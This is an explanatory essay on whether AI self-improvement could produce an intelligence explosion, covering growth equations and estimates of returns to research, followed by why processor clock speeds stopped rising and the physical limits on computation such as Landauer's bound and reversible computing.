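Steady technical progress can bring a sudden jump in value. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considered an AI system whose error rate falls exponentially until it passes the human rate. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a wrong one costs $10, people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and the system's error rate halves every year. A human decision is then worth 45 cents on average (0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $10). The system adds nothing while its error rate is 20 or 10 per cent, because people still do better. One year after it matches them, its error rate is 2.5 per cent and each decision is worth 72.5 cents, halfway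 from the human value to the $1 maximum. The following year adds 14 cents and the year after that 7 cents.

Felten argued that this pattern fell far short of an intelligence explosion, since the gains on each task soon level off. A reader replied that human life would change just as much if AI jumped from less useful than people to nearly perfect on most tasks. Felten's model also leaves out cost. Where mistakes do little harm, people may use a system that makes twice as many as a person does if it costs a hundredth as much, so the jump in usefulness can come before the system matches human accuracy.

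Some measures also have a ceiling, which in chess is perfect play. Felten imagined a player who errs on 1 per cent of moves, so that roughly half of its 50-move games contain no error. Against a perfect opponent, this player would score half the points in the error-free games, and so at least 25 per cent overall. By the Elo formula, the perfect opponent can be at most about 200 points stronger. Research by Ken Regan on the error rates of top programs suggested a limit of around 3,600 points. The best programs were then rated about 3,400 to 3,500, so Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years on either scale.

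In the records that Thompson and colleagues collected, the best program of 2019 had a rating of 3,547, just below Regan's limit. A correspondence chess master who commented on Felten's post doubted that programs were so close to perfection and suggested testing them on positions with seven or fewer pieces, for which perfect play is already known. Researchers could count how often a program without access to the solutions makes mistakes in those positions.

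A program that reached the ceiling could still improve by playing equally well with less computing power. Its rating would not change, but the same hardware could run more copies of it. For AI that does research, this kind of improvement may matter as much as better answers.

### Equations for self-improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that a designer's output rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. The rate of improvement would be

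dI/dt = k log I

where k is a constant. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. With logarithms to base 10, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would add only three times as much per year as one with an intelligence of 10, and its percentage growth would be 33 times slower.

The description "barely faster than a straight line" also depends on the scale. If we exponentiate I, as ExpElo does with Elo, the same history grows roughly as T^T, which eventually overtakes every exponential. But the date when a machine first reaches a given level of ability, such as beating the best human programmer, is the same on every scale. Taking logarithms therefore can't remove a mathematical singularity, a fixed date before which ability passes every possible level. Felten's equation has no singularity on either scale.

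Economists often use a more flexible equation, dI/dt = k I^r, in which r determines how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. Every case in the table starts with I = 1 and a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Quadratic |
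| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | Infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and when r is above 1, each takes less time. Squaring the scale moves r closer to 1 but never across it, changing 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.5 to 1.25. Taking the logarithm has a larger effect because it turns exponential growth into linear growth, but if r is above 1, the logarithm of I still becomes infinite on the same date as I.

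Felten had dismissed values of r above 1 in the first post of his Princeton CITP series, because virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that human output had done so over the long run. Annual population growth rose from 0.001 per cent to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought reaching even 10 or 100 per cent a year would count as a singularity for most people.

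Logarithmic returns can produce much faster growth than Felten's equation does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a formula in which the percentage growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort. If AI makes research effort grow in proportion to the level of technology, I, the equation becomes dI/dt = k I log I. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially, although I remains finite at every date. The only difference from Felten's equation is that the logarithm determines the percentage gain instead of the absolute gain. We can't determine from chess records which equation applies to AI research, because chess programs weren't designing their successors.

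### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time each round of this takes the "generation time", and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. If they take two years to double the computers' speed, the faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if each round of improvement takes at least a month, at most 12 can happen in a year. There is then no singularity, however large the improvements are, as long as each is finite.

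Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, since training runs and building chip factories take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes a plausible course in four phases. Growth starts at today's exponential rate, speeds up as AI shortens each generation, settles into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off at some limit on ability. Ord stresses that this could still be dangerous, because AI research running ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year.

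He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from short records. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would be faster than exponential, but if they kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, they would never lead to a singularity.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists avoid part of the problem of scale by measuring software efficiency instead of intelligence. If researchers halve the computation an AI system needs for a task, the same chips can do twice as much of that work, so a doubling has a clear meaning at any level. Their usual equation for the growth of efficiency, A, is

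dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, L is proportional to A, and the equation takes the earlier form with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort.

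Most of the estimates in the table come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The figure for the US economy is from Erdil and colleagues, who divided productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by growth in research effort of 5.15 per cent.

| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.27 | Not given |
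| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All but one of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimates allow for this but don't show that it would happen. The inputs are uncertain too, and Erdil and colleagues found only weak statistical evidence in the US data that research effort had affected productivity at all.

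Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, as well as more efficient. Otherwise the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because it spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks. He puts the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

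The capability estimate looks more comfortable, but it relies on METR's time horizon, which Ord thinks is probably the wrong tool for this purpose. It also depends on Tadepalli's assumption about how research work is divided between short and long tasks.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, followed the whole loop from better software to more capable AI and back to faster research. They took the returns to research to be about 1. From Epoch AI's data they estimated that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

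One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff had reported working about four times as fast with AI. If the 16 points produced all of that gain, each point raised working speed by 9 per cent (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The natural logarithm of 1.09 is 0.087, so the strength of the loop is about 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56, which is below the required threshold of 1. Dividing every index point into two would double the 6.5 and halve the 0.087, so this result doesn't depend on the units.

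Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, since the average covers a period that began when AI gave engineers little measurable help. METR later found that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, which suggests that the gain per point has risen, though not by how much.

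AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which may weaken the feedback. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowed for this by giving compute about two thirds of the weight in research effort and labour one third. Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 26 per cent (2^(1/3) = 1.26), and the effective returns fall by about two thirds, to below 1. The outcome depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this, but their results ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

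Training compute could also be a limit, because some of the best algorithmic advances help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop improving capability once training compute stops growing.

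## Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

A processor with a faster clock finishes every calculation sooner, including the chains of dependent steps that extra processors can't shorten. Clock speeds rose steadily for 25 years. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* traces Intel's PC processors from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a 760-fold rise, or about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, processors would have reached about 1,300 GHz by 2026, but the fastest ones on sale run at about 6 GHz.

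### What happens in one clock cycle

A processor keeps its intermediate results in small storage circuits called latches. At each tick of the clock, a row of latches releases its values into a network of logic gates. Each gate is a few transistors that combine signals, for example by outputting a 1 only if both inputs are 1. The signals pass along wires from gate to gate and must reach the next row of latches before the next tick. If the clock ticks too soon, the latches store a wrong value, so the slowest path on the chip sets the shortest possible time between ticks.

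Engineers measure that path with a unit called FO4, the time that an inverter, the simplest gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, estimated it at 36 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for transistors with 100-nanometre gates. They added up the parts of a cycle as follows:

cycle = useful logic + latch (1 FO4) + uneven arrival of the tick across the chip (0.3 FO4) + irregular ticking (0.5 FO4)

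With 6 FO4 of useful logic, the cycle lasts 7.8 FO4, or 281 picoseconds, which gives a clock rate of about 3.6 GHz. A faster clock requires either faster gates or fewer gates between successive rows of latches.

### Longer pipelines

A pipeline divides the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, so there are fewer gates between latches. While one instruction is in the third stage, the next is in the second and the one after that is in the first.

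Pipelining raises throughput but also increases latency. If an instruction needs 60 FO4 of logic and each stage adds 1.8 FO4 of overhead, a single-stage processor has a cycle of 61.8 FO4. Splitting the logic into ten stages of 6 FO4 cuts the cycle to 7.8 FO4, so the clock runs almost eight times as fast and the processor can finish almost eight times as many instructions per second. But each instruction now takes 78 FO4, 26 per cent longer than before.

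Intel's clock rates rose about 60-fold between 1990 and 2002. Hrishikesh and colleagues attributed a factor of eight to faster gates and a factor of seven to shorter pipeline stages, which shrank from 84 FO4 to 12. Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, gave manufacturing more of the credit in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), dividing a 50-fold rise during the 1990s into a factor of 13 from manufacturing and 4 from design. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues estimate in *CPU DB* that faster transistors alone would have raised clock rates to only about 500 MHz. Pipelines grew from two stages in Intel's 80386, from 1985, to more than 30 in the last version of the Pentium 4.

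Lengthening the pipeline eventually stopped helping because programs do not supply a steady stream of independent instructions. An instruction that needs the previous result has to wait for it, and with more stages it waits more cycles. Programs also branch, depending on results that the processor doesn't have yet. The processor predicts which way the program will go, and after a wrong prediction it throws away the work in the pipeline and starts again. In simulations by Hrishikesh and colleagues, cutting the useful logic per stage from 10 FO4 to 6 raised the clock rate by 50 per cent but performance by only about 9 per cent. Even shorter stages reduced performance. They concluded that longer pipelines could at best double the speed of ordinary programs.

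Intel never collected most of that remaining gain, because processors were already getting too hot.

### Dennard's rules

Whenever a gate's output changes, its transistors charge or discharge the wires and gates connected to it. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance, C, which is the charge needed per volt, and to the square of the supply voltage, V. If the clock runs at frequency f, the power used for switching is

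P = C V² f

where C counts only the circuits that switch in an average cycle. Engineers call this dynamic power.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions shrink by the same factor. That factor has typically been 1.4 per generation of chips, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area. The middle column below follows the calculation of power per unit area in the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012), and the last column repeats it with the voltage held fixed.

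| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

Under Dennard's rules, each generation of chips had twice as many gates, which ran 1.4 times as fast, and produced no more heat per square millimetre.

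Manufacturers never followed the rules exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts for years so that chips would work with other parts, then lowered it only in proportion to the square root of the transistors' dimensions. Longer pipelines also raised clock rates faster than the rules assumed. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, according to Danowitz and colleagues, dimensions shrank 16-fold and voltage fell fourfold, while the clock rate rose 200-fold. There were 16² times as many gates per unit area, each with a sixteenth of the capacitance, so power per unit area should have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4², or 200. The measured rise up to 2005 was a little over 32-fold, because designers had found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle circuits.

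The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put the practical limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, which processors had already reached. In The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), Gelsinger warned that unless designs changed, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor within about ten years and as hot as the sun's surface by 2015.

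### Leakage and dark silicon

Lowering the voltage further would have solved the problem if transistors did not leak current. A transistor is a switch that blocks current with an energy barrier, and the voltage needed to turn it on is called the threshold voltage. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, so a few cross the barrier even when the switch is off. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts lets about ten times as many electrons through.

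Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage, but transistors with lower thresholds leak more current when switched off, and heat increases the leakage. The National Research Council gives figures for a billion switched-off transistors, each a tenth of a micrometre wide. At a threshold of around 800 millivolts, which was once typical, they would leak about a millionth of an ampere in total. They would leak one ampere at 200 millivolts and ten amperes at 100 millivolts.

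Once leakage became a noticeable share of a chip's power use, manufacturers stopped lowering the threshold voltage. Transistors switch slowly unless the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so the supply voltage stopped falling at around 1 volt. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* describes a second leak, through the insulating layer between a transistor's control terminal and the channel below, which began when the layer was less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers fixed this leak with a new insulator based on hafnium, which let transistors continue to shrink. The new insulator did not reduce the first leak, which comes from the thermal spread of the electrons' energies.

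If the voltage stays fixed, each new generation of chips fits twice as many transistors into the same area but cuts the power each one uses at a given clock rate by a factor of only 1.4. A chip with a fixed power budget can then run about 70 per cent of its transistors at once after one generation, half after two and less than a fifth after five. Engineers call the unpowered part dark silicon. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) repeated a forecast that 99 per cent of a chip would soon be dark.

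Designers have reduced the problem by running circuits more slowly and giving more of the chip to memory, which by Gelsinger's estimate uses about a tenth as much power as logic. They also add circuits specialised for one kind of work. The National Research Council compared chips made with similar manufacturing processes and found that specialised ones were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors.

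### Two slower cores instead of one fast one

The equation for dynamic power also explains why manufacturers turned to chips with several cores. A core running at half the clock rate gives its gates twice as long to switch, so it can use a lower voltage. If 80 per cent of the original voltage is enough, each core uses 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32 of the original dynamic power, and two cores together use 0.64.

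| Design | Throughput | Time per task | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core at full clock rate and voltage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two cores, half clock rate, full voltage | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two cores, half clock rate, 80% voltage | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Three cores, half clock rate, 80% voltage | 1.5 | 2 | 0.96 |

All of the saving comes from the lower voltage. The throughput figures assume that the work divides evenly among the cores.

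For years, processor designers had accepted large increases in power for smaller gains in speed. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel's processors which found that, with the effects of better manufacturing removed, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the i486 of 1989 but used 23 times the power, or about four times the energy per instruction. It also needed far more transistors. Fred Pollack of Intel had observed that doubling the area of a single processor raised its performance by only about 40 per cent, whereas two separate processors could do twice as much on suitable work.

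The supply voltage can't keep falling, because it must stay above the transistors' threshold voltage. The National Research Council estimated that simpler, slower cores could cut the energy per instruction by at most a factor of ten compared with the fastest single processors of the time.

### Forecasts of 10 GHz and the 2004 cancellation

Intel had reason to be optimistic about clock rates because an earlier forecast had been too low. In 1989 it predicted that processors in 2000 would run at more than 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 launched in 2000 at 1.5 GHz.

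The next forecasts were much bolder. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, Intel expected to have processors running at 10 GHz on less than 1 volt in 2005. Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 in the same paper where he warned that power consumption would become "prohibitively large" if designs continued as before. In June, Intel (2001) announced transistors that would allow processors of nearly 20 GHz in about 2007.

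Some of these expectations later looked like records of actual clock speeds. Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* runs to 2016, but its figures from 2001 onwards come from the 2002 update of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, so most of them were projections.

Intel gave up on raising clock speeds in 2004. Burt's *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (2004) reported that in May the company cancelled the next version of the Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, and brought forward its dual-core chips. In October it cancelled the 4 GHz version of the existing design and stayed at 3.8 GHz. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel did not sell a processor with a standard clock rate of 4 GHz until 2014. Craig Barrett, the chief executive, told Gibson (2004),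 in *Intels Barrett*, that people inside Intel called the change "the right-hand turn". He said the company could keep adding transistors but could not keep running more of them faster, because they gave off too much heat.

Clock rates have risen slowly since then. Intel's Core i9-14900KF, released in 2023, can reach 6.0 GHz on its best cores, an increase of about 2.4 per cent a year since the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4.

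Chips for AI have slower clocks and far more arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has an advertised speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at about 1.83 GHz, or about 540,000 per cycle. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another, so Nvidia could choose many slow units over a few fast ones.

### The 9.2 GHz record

Overclockers, who run processors faster than the manufacturer allows, give some idea of how fast a chip can run when heat is no longer the main obstacle. heise online's *Record clock speed* describes how a Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx ran one core of a Core i9-14900KF at 9,206 MHz in May 2026, about 1.5 times its highest rated speed. The team cooled the chip with liquid helium, which boils at −269°C, and switched off one of its eight fast cores and all of the slower ones. Only one core had to reach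 the record speed, and only briefly. Overclockers test dozens or even hundreds of processors to choose one for such an attempt.

Heat clearly accounts for part of the gap between 6 and 9.2 GHz, but extreme cooling has brought little progress for years. *9206 MHz* (Hofer, 2026) gives the record that stood from 2014 to 2022 as 8,723 MHz, so better transistors and the use of helium added less than 6 per cent in 12 years. Even at very low temperatures, gates and wires take time to pass a signal on, and at 9.2 GHz a signal has only 109 picoseconds to get from one row of latches to the next. Colder coolant also causes practical problems such as ice and mechanical stress on the circuit board. It is unclear from the attempt which of these obstacles came first, but the result makes a 20 GHz version of the same chip look out of reach with any amount of cooling.

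### Faster programs at the same clock rate

A processor can run a single program faster without a faster clock if it does more in each cycle. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compares scores on a standard set of programs, each running on one core. Scores rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52 per cent a year. A 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 scored 8.1 in February 2004, and a 2.9 GHz Pentium G850 scored 31.7 in June 2011. The score almost quadrupled, growing by about 20 per cent a year, even though the clock rate fell by 9 per cent, because the newer chip did more than four times as much work per cycle.

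Designers achieved this with larger on-chip memories, better branch prediction, and circuits that search ahead for instructions whose inputs are ready. These methods face diminishing returns of the kind Pollack described. In the 2017 edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimated that single-core performance grew 12 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015 and only 3.5 per cent a year after that.

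Apple's laptop chips have done better since. The M1 of 2020 scored about 2,350 for one core on Geekbench 6, and the M6 scored 4,458 six years later, a gain of about 11 per cent a year. Almost two thirds of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from raising the clock rate from 3.2 to 4.78 GHz. Apple could raise it this much because it started well below the fastest clock rates on the market. Serial computation is still getting faster, but at this rate its speed takes more than six years to double, compared with about 20 months in the late 1990s.

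Clock rate alone is now a poor guide to how fast a program will run. One reason is that processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) found no connection between a system's clock rate and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second. While clock rates rose 50-fold in the 1990s, according to Gelsinger, the time needed to fetch something from main memory stayed almost constant, so a fetch that once took as long as a few instructions came to take as long as hundreds. A program that must read one item to find out where the next is stored gains very little from a faster clock.

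### Why wires became slower than gates

Distance causes delays within the chip as well. The time a signal takes to cross a plain wire is roughly proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance. Both are proportional to length, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long to cross.

When every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, a short wire between neighbouring gates becomes 1.4 times shorter, but its cross-section halves. Its resistance rises by a factor of 1.4 and its capacitance falls by the same factor, so its delay stays the same. The gates become 1.4 times faster, so the wire's delay takes up more of the clock cycle. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip has twice the resistance and about the same capacitance, so its delay doubles. Relative to the gates, it is almost three times slower after a single generation.

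Engineers break long wires into segments and place a gate called a repeater between segments to strengthen the signal. With ten segments, each segment has a hundredth of the original delay, so the whole wire has a tenth of it, plus the time taken by the repeaters. Engineers also reserve the upper layers of the chip for thicker, faster wires. Markov reports that by 2010 chips had up to 16 layers of wiring, and that half to four fifths of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters. Wires had overtaken gates as the main source of delay around 2000, and a signal could no longer cross a chip in one cycle. At much higher clock rates, even light could barely cross it in that time.

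Several small cores suit these conditions better than one large one because most signals stay within a core, where the wires are short. Only messages between cores travel over long wires.

### Superconducting, optical and other fast logic

A transistor can switch much faster on its own than a processor built from such transistors can run, because in each clock cycle a signal has to pass through a dozen or so gates, each driving several others, as well as the wires and a latch. The transistors that Intel announced in 2001 could switch more than a trillion times per second, yet Intel expected only about 20 GHz from processors built with them. Processors of the generation in which Intel planned to use those transistors ran at only 3 to 4 GHz because of heat.

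Superconducting logic has come closest to escaping both limits. It represents data with tiny pulses of current that flow without resistance, so it can switch very fast with very little energy. In 2020 Koki Ishida and colleagues in Japan demonstrated a complete 4-bit processor running at 32 GHz on 6.5 milliwatts. The processor is slower than its clock rate suggests, because every gate is its own pipeline stage. A step that needs twelve gates in a row takes twelve cycles, or 375 picoseconds, which is longer than one cycle of a 3 GHz silicon processor. The circuits also need cooling to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes at least 74 watts of refrigeration power, and several times more in practice. Nobody has yet built superconducting memory nearly as dense as ordinary memory chips.

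Other semiconductors offer less than their reputation suggests. Small frequency-dividing circuits made of indium phosphide have worked at around 200 GHz, but they contain far fewer transistors than a processor. A study cited by the National Research Council found that transistors made from exotic materials offered at most a twofold gain at the same power. Most of these devices, including those made from carbon nanotubes, control current with an energy barrier, so they leak for the same reason as silicon transistors. In 2019 a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. It ran programs, but far more slowly than an ordinary chip.

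Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) summarises an argument by Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon that only a switch that works on different physical principles, and so can run at a much lower voltage, could decisively break the power limit. The candidates so far tend to be slow. Tunnelling transistors, which let electrons pass through a barrier instead of over it, carry too little current to switch quickly. Microscopic mechanical relays could run on a few tenths of a volt, but each takes about a nanosecond to move, so a chain of twelve would limit the clock rate to about 80 MHz.

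Light carries signals quickly and with little loss, but one beam hardly affects another, so it's hard to build an optical computer in which one signal switches the next. The optical processors demonstrated so far mostly multiply numbers in parallel and leave the other steps to electronics. In 2025 the company Lightelligence reported one with more than 16,000 optical components, which multiplied a list of 64 numbers by a 64-by-64 table at a clock rate of 1 GHz. Its very short delay could help with problems that repeat this operation many times, but it is not a faster general-purpose processor. Optical links are more developed. Markov points to Intel's 2013 demonstration of a link carrying 100 gigabits per second, meant to replace copper cables between neighbouring chips. Such links save power and carry more data between processors, which helps parallel computation much more than it helps a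 single chain of dependent steps.

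## The limits that physics sets on any computer

Heat, leakage and slow wires limited silicon processors to a few gigahertz, but a different technology might avoid some of these problems. Other limits follow from physical laws and apply to every computer, whatever it is made of. Most lie so far beyond present machines that they have no practical effect, but the speed of light already influences how engineers build processors.

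### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If a circuit resets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, the record of that value has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least energy this releases is

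E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on this scale, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Ordinary logic gates erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts the loss in most processors at up to one bit per gate per clock cycle.

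Today's chips use far more than the minimum energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one gate takes 10^−16 to 10^−13 joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum for erasing one bit. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation, or about 250 million times the limit, although each operation erases many bits. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about seven times as much energy as that operation.

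Ordinary silicon will probably stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's limit. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs ten to a hundred times that minimum energy, and each switch also has to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of roughly five. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, its average pace since 2000, a 200-fold gain will take about 21 years.

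Landauer's minimum also applies only to infinitely slow operations. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, add a term for speed:

energy per operation = kT ln 2 + af

f is the number of operations a processor performs per second, and a is a constant that depends on the device. The estimate of a from one Intel chip is 10^−20 joule-seconds. At that value, the second term is larger even at a few operations per second.

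This favours parallel computation. If one processor has to do ten times as many steps in the same time, f rises tenfold, each step uses about ten times as much energy, and the total energy rises a hundredfold. Ten processors at the original speed need only ten times the energy. But the formula describes idealised devices. In an ordinary circuit, a slower clock saves energy per operation only if engineers also lower the voltage, as in multi-core chips, or redesign the circuit.

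### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the heat that Landauer's principle says erasing information must release, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. One suitable component, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

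A computer that never erased anything would soon fill its memory with leftover inputs and intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to clear them without erasure. The computer copies its final answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state.

A long calculation still produces many intermediate results before the computer can run it backwards. Bennett later devised a scheme that stores only some stages and recomputes the others, and Li and Vitányi, in *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*, proved that it covers the most steps for a given amount of extra memory. According to the formula in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, a calculation with 2^k stages needs memory for about k stages, but the computer has to run about 3^k. With 1,024 stages, k is 10, so the computer stores about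 ten stages and does about 58 times as much work. Programs designed for reversible machines from the start may need less.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly, because a circuit can recover most of its energy only if its voltages change gradually, and even then it loses some as heat. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of frictionless billiard balls that would need no power. But Bennett calculated that the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions.

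The remaining heat matters more as a machine grows, because heat leaves through the surface, which grows more slowly than the volume. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) calculates how this limits a spherical computer of radius R. The number of operations per second that an ordinary computer can sustain grows only with its surface area, R², while a reversible computer can reach R^2.5, which is still less than the R³ growth in volume. A sphere with ten times the radius holds a thousand times as much hardware, but it can sustain only 100 times as many operations per second if it is an ordinary computer and about 316 times as many if it is reversible.

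Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts energy use to a quarter. That is the energy used per second, so each operation uses half as much. Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one at full speed with half the power, if the work can be divided between them. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's Ice River test chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. That saving is tiny compared with the gap between present chips and Landauer's limit.

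### How energy limits speed

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least

t = πħ / 2E

to reach a state that a measurement can always distinguish from the starting one. The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat such a change as the elementary step of a computation, equivalent to flipping a bit.

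*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof of the bound. A quantum state can combine several energy levels E_n, each with probability p_n. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t has a real part, the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ), and an imaginary part, minus the sum of p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). Both must be zero when the two states are fully distinguishable. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). If we set x to E_n t/ħ and average over the levels, the cosine and sine terms vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), where E is the average energy. Rearranging gives the bound t ≥ πħ/(2E).

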